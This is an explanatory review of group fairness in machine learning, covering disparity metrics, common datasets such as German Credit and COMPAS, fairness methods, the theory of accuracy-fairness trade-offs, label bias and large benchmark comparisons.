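# Accuracy and Fairness in Prediction: What Comparisons Across Many Small Datasets Show

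## Group fairness, the small datasets and the methods compared on them

Group fairness in machine learning concerns how a model's predictions differ between groups of people, such as women and men. Banks, courts and employers use such models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will be arrested again. The models learn from past records, and their predictions can be favourable, or wrong, more often for one group than for another.

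A fairness method is a procedure meant to shrink these differences. It often reduces accuracy somewhat, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to measure by how much. They mostly use public datasets with about a hundred to tens of thousands of records. In the smaller ones, the gap between two groups is calculated from a few dozen people, so a method can appear to help or harm by chance. How much to trust the published comparisons depends largely on whether the gains they report are larger than this chance variation.

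### A credit-risk classifier

German Credit, one of the most popular of these datasets, describes 1,000 loans made between 1973 and 1975. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) lists twenty features for each loan, including its amount, length in months and purpose (such as a car, furniture or education), and the borrower's checking account status, savings, time in the current job, housing and age. The recorded outcome is "good" for 700 loans and "bad" for 300. The repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, defines "good" as meaning that the borrower complied with the contract. Bad loans are heavily overrepresented, so the 30% does not show how often the bank's borrowers failed to pay.

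The sensitive attribute is the characteristic whose groups a study compares. Here it is usually sex. The data are commonly read as covering 310 women and 690 men, but according to the corrected release, that reading is wrong because the coding does not cleanly separate the sexes.

A classifier turns the features into a predicted outcome. Logistic regression, the simplest one in common use, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability; above a threshold, usually one half, the prediction is "good". Training means choosing the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Since a model can fit the records it has already seen better than new ones, researchers hold some back and measure performance only on those. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, trained a logistic regression on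 70% of German Credit and tested it on the other 300 records. They published rates, which correspond to these counts:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, predicted good (true positives) | 58 | 128 | 186 |
| Good, predicted bad (false negatives) | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Bad, predicted good (false positives) | 21 | 47 | 68 |
| Bad, predicted bad (true negatives) | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Total | 88 | 212 | 300 |

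### Measuring accuracy and disparity

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded outcome, here (186 + 23) / 300 = 0.697. A bank that approved everybody would have been equally accurate, because 209 of the 300 borrowers were good. The classifier predicted "bad" for 46 people and was wrong about 23 of them.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the true positive rate (the share of good borrowers predicted good, 186/209 = 0.890) and the true negative rate (the share of bad borrowers predicted bad, 23/91 = 0.253), giving 0.571. Approving everybody gives 0.5. Neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy accounts for the cost of an error. The cost matrix supplied with the dataset makes approving a bad borrower five times as expensive as turning away a good one.

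A disparity measure quantifies how differently a model treats the groups. Most of the common ones use only the rates below, each computed within one group. The base rate is the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive, so it doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

| Rate | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 59/88 = 0.6705 | 150/212 = 0.7075 | 0.037 |
| Share predicted good | 79/88 = 0.8977 | 175/212 = 0.8255 | 0.072 |
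| True positive rate | 58/59 = 0.9831 | 128/150 = 0.8533 | 0.130 |
| False positive rate | 21/29 = 0.7241 | 47/62 = 0.7581 | 0.034 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between men and women in the share predicted good, which is 0.072 here. (Le Quy and colleagues report 0.077, although the counts reproduce their accuracy and balanced accuracy.) The gap favours women, who had the lower base rate in this test set. Because the measure does not use the recorded outcomes, a lender could bring it to zero by approving men and women at the same rate, even if it chose carefully among the men and at random among the women.

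*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two criteria that take the outcome into account. Under equal opportunity, people who will repay have the same chance of getting the loan whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, which is 0.130 here. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so people who will not repay must have the same chance of getting the loan in every group.

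Researchers combine the two equalized odds gaps into one number in different ways. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source fairness library, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger gap, which is 0.130 here. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, average the gaps, which would give 0.082, and Le Quy and colleagues add them, which gives about 0.164. From here on, the equalized odds difference means the larger gap unless a study defines it differently.

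The disparate impact ratio divides the two shares predicted good instead of subtracting them, so 1 means no difference. Fairlearn divides the lower share by the higher, which gives 0.92 here. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, divide the disadvantaged group's share by the other group's, which gives 1.09 if women are treated as the disadvantaged group. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. The classifier predicted "bad" for 10.2% of women and 17.5% of men, and the ratio of those shares is 0.59, though the difference is still 0.072.

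Many papers call a model fair when the ratio exceeds 0.8, the "four-fifths rule". This classifier passes comfortably when the ratio is computed on approvals but fails when it is computed on refusals. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where failing it serves as preliminary evidence of discrimination, and Fairlearn warns that it has no validity outside that setting.

### Three places to intervene

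Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not solve the problem, because other features carry much of the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings. Fairness methods therefore intervene more actively, at one of three points.

Preprocessing changes the training data. In reweighting, each record gets a weight that depends on its group and outcome: the number of such records one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number there actually are. German Credit has 201 good and 109 bad loans to women. If sex and outcome were unrelated, 70% of the 310 women, or 217, would be good. Each good loan to a woman therefore gets the weight 217/201 = 1.08 and each bad one 93/109 = 0.85. For men the weights are 0.97 for good loans and 1.08 for bad ones. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 70%, and training goes ahead as usual. (In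 a real experiment the weights come from the training records alone.)

In-processing changes the training itself. An ordinary logistic regression minimises prediction error. The prejudice remover, a method in both Friedler's and Chen's comparisons, adds a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. Training then minimises

prediction error + η × dependence on the sensitive attribute,

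together with the usual term that keeps the weights small. A feature that improves accuracy slightly but separates women from men strongly may no longer be worth a large weight.

Postprocessing adjusts a trained model's output without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues start from a score, such as the predicted probability of repayment, and give each group its own threshold. To equalise true positive rates in the German Credit example, one could lower the threshold for men until about 147 of the 150 good male borrowers passed, which would probably also let through more of the 62 bad ones. One could instead raise the threshold for women until only 50 of the 59 good female borrowers passed. Both options close the gap, but the second does so only by refusing women who would have repaid. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because two rates have to match at once, and it can require randomising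 some decisions.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) sets out the practical limits of each approach. Preprocessing works with almost any learning algorithm, but gives no direct control over what the algorithm then optimises. In-processing gives that control, but only if one can alter the training procedure. Postprocessing needs only the predictions and the sensitive attribute, so it suits a model bought from someone else, but each applicant's group must be known when the decision is made. Changing data or predictions by group may also raise legal problems.

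Many methods also have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness. In the prejudice remover, this setting is η. Setting it to zero removes the fairness penalty, and Friedler and colleagues tried values up to 300. They also tested a preprocessing method that makes the distribution of each feature more alike across groups, with a setting λ that runs from 0 (no fairness adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). A third method in their benchmark limits the covariance between predictions and the sensitive attribute to a value c, so smaller values are stricter and c = 0 is the strictest. A method with such a setting produces a range of classifiers, so a result at one setting applies only to that setting. Reweighting in its basic form has no such setting, because the counts determine the weights.

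### Splits and seeds

The 300 test borrowers in the table were drawn at random from 1,000, and the model trained on the other 700. A different draw would have changed both groups, and every number above would have changed somewhat. Each division into training and test records is called a split. A computer generates the split from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same split. Seeds also fix any random choices made during training, such as a neural network's initial weights.

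Fixing the seed lets researchers run every method on the same split, so that differences between methods do not come from differences in the training and test records. Repeating the comparison with other seeds shows how much the results depend on the split. Friedler and colleagues used ten splits per dataset, with two thirds of the records for training, and concluded that a single split is not enough. Chen and colleagues used fifty splits, with 70% of the records for training.

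### The usual datasets

Papers on fairness methods often reuse the same few datasets. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, observe that most such papers use a handful at most, and they wrote software that fetches twenty in the hope that future papers would use at least that many. The table lists seven common datasets. The sizes come from Le Quy and colleagues, except those for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, which come from Chen and colleagues and from Hirzel and Feffer.

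| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion in a fire department | Race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Sex, age |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Share of Black residents |
| COMPAS | 6,172 (7,214 before cleaning) | New arrest within two years | Race, sex |
| MEPS | 15,830 to 18,849, by version | High use of health care | Race |
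| Law School | 20,798 | Passing the bar exam | Race, sex |
| Adult | 48,842 (45,222 without missing values) | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |

The Ricci dataset comes from a US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam, and anyone with a combined score of 70 or more counts as promoted. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a community rather than a person, and the groups are communities above and below a 6% share of Black residents. Because the crime rate is continuous, researchers also use the dataset for regression, which predicts a number and needs different disparity measures. For classification, they divide the rate into high and low.

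The COMPAS records describe defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities scored in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the records were compiled from court files, jail records and the scores themselves for an outside audit of racial bias in the tool. Le Quy and colleagues count a new arrest as the positive outcome, while Chen and colleagues count the absence of one. This choice does not affect the demographic parity and equalized odds differences, but it changes the equal opportunity difference, which is calculated only from defendants with the positive outcome.

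One dataset can support several tests. In Adult, for example, race and sex pose separate problems. A scenario is a dataset paired with one choice of sensitive attribute. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection so far, with 136 scenarios from 44 datasets of 118 to more than 3.2 million records. They ran seven fairness methods and a baseline on every scenario with five seeds, which produced 5,440 models.

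Comparisons need many datasets because the ranking of the methods changes between datasets, and Simson and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. Results on small datasets are uncertain because a few people can change them. When Hardt and colleagues defined their criteria, they set this uncertainty aside by assuming that the underlying rates "can be estimated to very high accuracy from samples". That assumption fails for the Ricci dataset. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression made no mistakes on its roughly 35 Ricci test records, so its demographic parity difference equalled the gap in base rates among those candidates, which was 0.17. The gap among all 118 candidates is 0.30.

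## What an accuracy-fairness trade-off is and when one must exist

Researchers use "trade-off" to mean three different things. One is a limit set by the population, the lowest disparity that any classifier could reach at each level of accuracy. Another is the curve that a single method traces as its setting changes, such as when the prejudice remover's η rises from zero. Often, though, the word just means that disparity and accuracy both fell from one trained model to another.

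Only the population limit can show that fairness requires giving up accuracy. If one method halves the disparity and loses three points of accuracy, a better method might halve it and lose only one point or none. Below, "trade-off curve" means the population limit.

### The trade-off curve in a small example

Write *a* for a required level of accuracy. The trade-off curve is the function

D(a) = the minimum of disparity(h) over all classifiers h with accuracy(h) ≥ a.

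The classifier h can be any that uses the available features, including one that decides some cases at random. Accuracy and disparity are values for the whole population, so they have no sampling error. Some papers instead maximise accuracy subject to a limit on disparity, which gives the same curve with the axes swapped. D(a) never falls as *a* rises, because a stricter accuracy requirement leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. It is zero at low levels of accuracy, since a lender that approves everybody treats the groups alike.

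Suppose a lender serves two groups of equal size, A and B. The features sort each group into three tiers of equal size and reveal nothing else. The table gives the probability that a member of each tier will repay.

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.567 |
| Group B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.400 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone whose probability exceeds 0.5: A's top two tiers and B's top tier. In group A, the rule is correct for 90% of the top tier, 60% of the middle tier and 80% of the bottom tier, which it refuses, so its average accuracy is 0.767. The average for group B is 0.733, so overall accuracy is 0.75. The lender approves two thirds of A and one third of B, a demographic parity difference of 0.33.

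The lender can close the gap by raising A's threshold until it refuses A's middle tier. Its decisions were correct for 60% of these people and are now correct for 40%. They make up a sixth of the population, so accuracy falls by 0.2/6 = 0.033, to 0.717. Lowering B's threshold to approve B's middle tier reduces accuracy by the same amount. The lender can also stop partway by reversing the decision for a random part of the tier, so the curve between the two end points is a straight line, along which accuracy falls by one point for every ten points of disparity removed.

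The loss in accuracy depends on how far each probability lies from the threshold of 0.5. If a person has probability p, approving them is right with probability p, and refusing them is right with probability 1 − p. Reversing the better decision therefore lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which is twice the distance between p and 0.5. The loss is 0.02 at p = 0.51 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. Both middle tiers lie 0.1 from the threshold, so it did not matter which group's threshold moved. If B's middle tier had a probability of 0.3, approving it would lower accuracy twice as much as refusing A's.

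A sensible lender starts with the reversals that lose the least accuracy for the disparity they remove, so each further equal cut in disparity loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* that the curve has this shape for equalized odds as well as demographic parity.

### Why separate thresholds are optimal

When fairness is measured by demographic parity, no classifier can beat a separate threshold for each group. The disparity depends only on how many people the lender approves in each group. For a given number of approvals in group A, accuracy is highest when the lender approves the members with the highest probabilities of repayment, which is what a threshold does. The same is true of group B. So for any classifier, there is a pair of thresholds (with a random draw among people exactly on a threshold)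 that is at least as accurate and has the same disparity.

Hardt and colleagues showed that two thresholds are also optimal for equal opportunity. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) derived a more general rule that also covers lenders who cannot use the sensitive attribute. For those lenders, the threshold varies from person to person, depending on how strongly the other features suggest membership of one group. If the lender can use the attribute, the rule reduces to one threshold per group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of result to several sensitive attributes.

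Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write the thresholds out. When group A has the higher approval rate, they are:

| | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + λ/(2π_A) | 1/2 − λ/(2π_B) |
| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − λ/r_A) | 1/(2 + λ/r_B) |

Here π_A is group A's share of the population, and r_A is the share of the population that belongs to A and has a positive outcome. λ is how much accuracy the lender is willing to give up for each unit of disparity removed. At λ = 0, all the thresholds are one half. In the example, π_A and π_B are both 0.5, so the demographic parity thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. They reach both middle tiers at λ = 0.1, the value found above. When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further because it takes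 fewer reversals to change that group's approval rate.

For equal opportunity, the two routes no longer involve the same loss. A's threshold reaches its middle tier at λ = 0.094 and B's at λ = 0.1, so the lender should tighten the rule for A.

For equalized odds, the limit comes from each group's ROC curve, the set of pairs of true and false positive rates attainable as its threshold moves. Both groups must have the same pair of rates, so that pair cannot lie above either curve. Hardt and colleagues note that the group with the worst performance determines the result. The lender may have to make its predictions for the other group less accurate than they could be, by deciding some of that group's cases at random. In the example, the solution that loses the least accuracy leaves group B's predictions unchanged and adds errors in group A until A's rates match B's.

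| Measure | Value at threshold 0.5 | Lowest accuracy cost of reaching zero | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.333 | 0.033 | Refuse A's middle tier or approve B's |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.299 | 0.028 | Refuse about 85% of A's middle tier |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.299 | 0.038 | Lower A's true positive rate to 0.583 and its false positive rate to 0.167 |

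All of this assumes the lender knows the true probabilities. A later section covers experiments on whether separate thresholds also do better when a model has to estimate those probabilities.

### Unequal base rates

Better features cannot always remove the trade-off. A perfect classifier approves exactly the people who will repay, so its approval rate for each group equals that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, so do the approval rates, as happened with the error-free logistic regression on the Ricci test records.

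In the three-tier example, the base rates differ by 0.167. To equalise approval rates, even a lender with perfect foresight would have to make wrong decisions about 16.7% of one group, or 8.3% of everybody. Demographic parity therefore limits accuracy to 0.917, however good the features are. Equalized odds sets no such limit, because a perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates.

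Real classifiers make mistakes, however, and equalized odds then usually reduces accuracy too. In the example, it reduced accuracy more than demographic parity did. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions and if randomisation is allowed, there is always a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly and beats guessing. The result gives little information about how accurate that classifier will be.

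Requiring both criteria at once lowers accuracy much more. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies both exactly is no more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction. Under equalized odds, the groups share one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The group with the larger share of good borrowers will then have a higher approval rate, unless good and bad borrowers have the same chance of approval, in which case the predictions carry no information about who will repay. In the example, the lender's most accurate option is to refuse everybody, which gives an accuracy of 0.517.

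Demographic parity can also reduce accuracy when the groups have equal base rates. Suppose one group has three equally sized tiers with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of a good outcome, while every member of the other group has probability 0.6. Both base rates are 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 approves two thirds of the first group and all of the second. There is no trade-off if the most accurate classifier already has zero disparity. If it does not, and nobody's probability is exactly at the threshold, reducing the disparity must lower accuracy. According to Menon and Williamson, the size of the loss depends on how closely the probability of a good outcome is aligned with the probability of belonging to a particular group.

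### How a model can improve on both counts

A trained model has to estimate the probabilities, and its errors can leave it well short of the trade-off curve. Suppose the training data contain few members of group B, and the model estimates the probability for B's top tier as 0.45 instead of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, it refuses everyone in B. Its accuracy is 0.683 and its demographic parity difference is 0.67.

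A fairness method that lowers B's threshold enough to approve the top tier raises accuracy to 0.75 and reduces the disparity to 0.33. If the method then closes the gap completely, accuracy falls to 0.717, which is still higher than at the start. A study that compared only the first and last models would report that fairness had improved accuracy by 3.3 points. That would describe the two models correctly, but the trade-off curve has not moved, and the last step towards parity still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

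Overfitting also makes it possible to improve accuracy and fairness together. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, mention an earlier suggestion that fairness constraints can make a model simpler, so that it fits the training records less closely but predicts new ones better. An improvement in both is therefore evidence that the original model could have been better, but it doesn't show that accuracy and fairness never conflict.

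### How close existing methods come to the limit

Wang and colleagues use the curve to divide disparity into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the population and the features, and no choice of classifier can remove it. Epistemic discrimination comes from how people build the model and is avoidable. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the best accuracy attainable at the same disparity.

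Nobody knows the true curve for a real dataset, because nobody knows each person's true probability. A trained classifier shows only that one combination of accuracy and disparity is possible, and a better combination may exist. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound on accuracy at each level of disparity. Their algorithm searches over the rates of correct and incorrect predictions in each group, since these determine both accuracy and disparity. For up to 20 rounds, it adds constraints to exclude rates that no classifier could achieve with the given features. Without these constraints, the bound was useless because it allowed almost 100% accuracy at every level of disparity.

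They then ran five fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of high school students' mathematics scores. Two of the methods let the user choose how much disparity to allow, so each traces a curve. When they started from a classifier close to the most accurate possible, their curves nearly reached the upper bound, and the curves stayed fairly close to it with more ordinary starting models. Wang and colleagues concluded that new methods have little left to gain on these standard datasets.

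The experiment was not designed to test whether the problem is solved for small datasets.

To remove estimation error, the researchers trained each method on the entire dataset and tested it on records from that same dataset. The result shows that the methods work well when the population is known, but not how well they work with 700 training records from German Credit. The bound also applies only to the features used, which were coarse. The German Credit version grouped loan amounts into three bands and loan lengths into two.

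The limit also depends on the features. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues erased feature values at random and filled each gap with the most common value. In Adult, they erased 10% of the values for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women. In COMPAS, they used the same rates for white and Black defendants, respectively. The best attainable accuracy under equalized odds fell as more values went missing. Collecting better data on the poorly recorded group may therefore reduce a disparity that is unavoidable with the data at hand.

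Sharma and colleagues estimate the curve more directly. They take an estimated probability for each person, apply the optimal thresholds at many values of λ, and calculate the expected error and disparity at each. On the Adult dataset, using probabilities from a logistic regression, their curve was better than those of all the fairness methods they compared it with. But the estimate depends on those probabilities, so if the regression underestimates them for group B's top tier, the curve will be wrong. A small sample also adds sampling error.

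Chai and colleagues ask the narrower question of how accurate one type of model, such as a particular neural network, could be at each level of disparity. They also search over each group's true positive and true negative rates, which turns the question into a small convex optimisation problem. Instead of using Wang's constraints, they cap overall accuracy at what ordinary training achieves. They cap accuracy within each group at that of the better of two ordinary models, one trained on everybody and one on that group alone. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA (about 200,000 face photographs), the estimated maximum accuracy fell noticeably as the limit on disparity tightened for demographic parity, but hardly changed for equalized odds. They concluded that equalized odds has no inherent trade-off with accuracy.

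That conclusion seems too strong, because the ceilings do not guarantee that any classifier can reach the rates in question. In the three-tier example, they would allow both groups a true positive rate of 0.853 and a true negative rate of 0.653. This satisfies equalized odds at the full accuracy of 0.75, but no classifier can achieve those rates with the three tiers, and the true maximum is 0.7125. A flat upper bound is compatible with a real cost, and the models that Chai and colleagues trained did lose some accuracy:

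| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Equalized odds gaps before | Equalized odds gaps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 63.9% | 38.9 | 1.0 |
| Adult | 85.2% | 83.5% | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 81.5% | 26.4 | 3.0 |

Each gap is the sum of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, in percentage points. "After" refers to the paper's own method, which retrains the network's last layer with a separate constant for each group and so works much like separate thresholds. The figures are averages of three runs. The accuracy losses of 1.1 to 1.7 points are small compared with the fall in disparity, and on COMPAS the reported spread in the original network's accuracy was 1.2 points.

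### When the recorded labels are wrong

So far we have treated the recorded outcome as the truth. Wick and colleagues object that this is often inconsistent. Researchers want a fairness method because they worry that past discrimination has distorted the labels, but they then measure accuracy against those same labels. If a hiring dataset records the decisions of managers who undervalued women, a model that corrects for this will look less accurate.

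When the recorded labels are wrong, parity can raise or lower true accuracy, depending on which decisions the lender changes. Suppose that in the three-tier example group B's true probabilities are the same as A's (0.9, 0.6 and 0.2), but the records wrongly show some of B's good borrowers as bad. If the lender reaches parity by approving B's middle tier, accuracy on the recorded labels still falls from 0.75 to 0.717, but accuracy on the true outcomes rises from 0.733 to 0.767. If the lender instead refuses A's middle tier, accuracy on the recorded labels is also 0.717, but true accuracy falls to 0.700.

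Wick and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, because they had no real data with unbiased labels. They generated some datasets from scratch and made others from COMPAS by treating its labels as correct and adding bias to them. They also assumed that the true outcome is unrelated to the sensitive attribute, an assumption known as "we're all equal", and removed records from COMPAS until it held. The fairer classifiers were more accurate than the unconstrained model on the unbiased labels, and the gap grew as the researchers added more label bias. On the biased labels, the fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate, as in most of the literature.

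This result depends heavily on the assumption that true outcomes are equal across groups. If they are, a model that predicts different rates must be wrong about at least one group. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can seem to assume its conclusion. They reply that a random classifier is also fair, so fairness does not guarantee accuracy. When they used COMPAS without removing records, the assumption failed, and fairness methods reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels when label bias was low. The methods improved accuracy only once the label bias was large.

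The kind of bias also matters. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) compares label bias with selection bias, in which the sample misrepresents the population. It starts from a hypothetical fair world where both groups have the same base rate. Label bias changes the outcomes but leaves the people and their features unchanged. A model's approval rates are then the same in the biased data as in the fair world, and reducing the gap between groups moves the model in the right direction. Selection bias changes who is in the data. If many of group B's good borrowers are missing, even the correct model will approve a smaller share of the B members who remain, and forcing the rates to be equal will overshoot. In Wick's simulations of selection bias, reweighting and an in-processing method both overshot and favoured the protected group.

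The data alone are often not enough to determine which correction is right. Favier and colleagues show that when a biased process could have produced a dataset, many versions of that process fit the data equally well. Each version implies different thresholds, so someone has to choose among them on grounds other than fit.

Real evidence is scarce, but *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one dataset with two sets of labels. The dataset, SchoolPerformance, has 856 student records, each labelled with a person's guess at how the student would do at school and with how the student actually did. The researchers trained models with several fairness methods on the guesses and averaged the results over five seeds. As fairness improved, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses tended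 to do worse on the actual results, so the usual way of ranking methods could favour the wrong ones.

This supports Wick's argument outside a simulation, though one small dataset and five seeds are too few to show how common the pattern is. The guesses may also differ from the results for reasons unrelated to sex or parental education, the two sensitive attributes. The actual results may themselves be biased, as Defrance and colleagues note.

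The main practical objection is that unbiased labels are rarely available. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with both biased and unbiased labels are rare and often small. Without a second set of labels, a claim that fairness improves true accuracy depends on an assumption about how the recorded labels are wrong. Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to judge whether the paper's assumptions fit a particular case. They point out that the COMPAS records come from a single county and that the outcome omits any crime that went undetected or happened after two years. The outcomes in German Credit are less open to prejudice than a manager's opinion, but the dataset's surplus of bad loans is a form of selection. Neither dataset includes a second, less biased outcome, so studies that use them can measure only the loss of accuracy on the recorded one.

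## How accuracy and disparity moved in the large comparisons of classifiers

When measured on the recorded labels, fairness methods usually reduce disparity and lower accuracy a little. But in many runs neither changes much, and in a sizeable minority both get worse. Published studies report very different figures for these outcomes, largely because they count different things.

### The FairGround experiment

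The broadest evidence comes from Simson and colleagues, who named their collection of datasets FairGround. They compared seven fairness methods with a baseline of ordinary logistic regression across 136 scenarios. One method, learning fair representations, preprocesses the data by replacing people's features with new ones that reveal as little as possible about their group. Another, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model during training to infer the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions, and penalises the classifier when those inferences are accurate.

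For every run, the researchers subtracted the logistic regression's score on the same scenario and seed to get a paired difference, the change in a measure between two models evaluated on the same split. They calculated it for balanced accuracy, the demographic parity difference, the equalized odds difference and the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). Their appendix defines the equalized odds difference using only true positive rates, so it is what this report calls the equal opportunity difference.

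Both disparity measures ranged from 0 to 1, and balanced accuracy ranged from about 0.2 to 1. In a large share of runs, however, the paired difference was 0.01 or less in either direction. Simson and colleagues interpret these runs as cases where popular fairness methods are ineffective. That interpretation is reasonable where the logistic regression had a large disparity to begin with, but where the disparity was already small, a method had little to reduce.

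A change of 0.01 also represents different numbers of people in different datasets. In the German Credit test set described earlier, changing the decision about one woman changes the approval rate for women by 1/88, or 0.011. A smaller change there means that hardly any predictions changed, or that the changes cancelled out. In FairGround's largest dataset, which has 3.2 million records, a change of 0.01 could represent thousands of people.

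Larger changes usually followed the familiar pattern, in which disparity and predictive performance fall together. Simson and colleagues describe this as a tendency and do not count how many runs followed it.

The ranking of the methods was unstable. Learning fair representations, adversarial debiasing and a method that searches over a grid of differently weighted models tended to rank well, but even their positions shifted a lot between scenarios. Adversarial debiasing often improved fairness but greatly reduced predictive performance. The rankings also depended on the choice of datasets. GerryFair, a method designed to protect many overlapping subgroups at once, had the lowest disparity at least once on each of the two measures in the full collection, but never on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

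Some runs failed because learning fair representations did not converge, or because it produced training data in which every record had the same label. Others exceeded the time limit, which was five hours in the last round of attempts. The total of 5,440 models includes every planned run, even those that never produced a usable model. A method's good average rank is less useful if the method can't run on some of the datasets.

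It is also unclear which postprocessing method the experiment tested. The main text describes separate thresholds for each group, but a supplementary table lists calibrated equalized odds, a different procedure that randomly changes some predictions. FairGround is therefore weak evidence about separate thresholds.

Simson and colleagues then looked for properties of a dataset that predict how much a method will change the results. For each method, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on properties such as size, missing values and the gap in base rates. For the equal opportunity difference, the property that mattered for every method was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute. This fits the theory in the previous section, where the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness depended on how closely the outcome was aligned with group membership. The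 gap in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial debiasing, the proportions of yes/no and whole-number columns mattered more.

These results are useful leads, but they don't show whether a property raises or lowers the outcome, or that it causes anything. The share of yes/no columns may simply identify particular datasets. FairGround contains four versions of German Credit and ten datasets drawn from the same US census survey, so its scenarios are not independent tests. The researchers call the experiment illustrative, not a definitive benchmark.

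### Five datasets and ten splits

The first widely used benchmark, by Friedler and colleagues, was much smaller. It tested four fairness methods and four ordinary classifiers on Ricci, Adult, German Credit and two versions of the COMPAS data, one of them limited to violent rearrests. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets.

Results for the same method also varied widely between splits. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the method that limits the covariance between predictions and the attribute had perhaps the best balance of accuracy and disparate impact ratio. But its ratio varied so much across the ten splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might still be a poor choice.

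Varying the setting of a single method showed the trade-off much more clearly than comparing different methods did. On Ricci, stricter settings of the covariance method increased fairness and lowered accuracy. On Adult, the same happened with the method that makes feature distributions more alike. Comparing different methods mixes this effect with differences in how well each method works.

Their most surprising result was that, across splits and settings, accuracy was correlated with the measures based on error rates within each group. They concluded that the accuracy-fairness trade-off mainly concerns measures based on the share of each group predicted positive, such as the demographic parity difference.

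Much of that correlation is arithmetic, however. The group-based measures included each group's own rates as well as comparisons between groups. In the German Credit example, 150 of the 209 good borrowers are men, so the overall true positive rate is

(150/209) × the men's rate + (59/209) × the women's rate.

A classifier that approves more of the good male borrowers raises both the men's rate and the overall rate, whatever happens to the gap. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a classifier can equalise error rates without losing accuracy. The published analysis also illustrates the correlation with only two pairings of a dataset and a method. The perfect classifier, discussed in the previous section, is a better argument that error rates can be equalised without losing accuracy.

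### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues ran far more repetitions. They took eight tasks from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, MEPS and a dataset of 30,488 clients of a Portuguese bank. They combined 17 methods, counting variants separately, with each of seven classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method could not run on two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of task, classifier and method, each with 50 splits.

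For each combination, they tested whether the 50 scores with the fairness method differed significantly from the 50 scores without it. (A later section asks whether such tests are valid for repeated splits of one dataset.)

| Measure | Significant change | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fell | 66% |
| Average over 11 performance measures | Fell | 53% |
| Demographic parity difference | Fell | 59% |
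| Equal opportunity difference | Fell | 52% |
| Average of the two equalized odds gaps | Fell | 50% |
| Error rate difference | Fell | 24% |

The 46% that Chen and colleagues highlight is an average over four disparity measures. It would be 54% without the error rate difference, which is the gap between groups in the share of wrong predictions. Methods that improved the other three measures often made this one worse.

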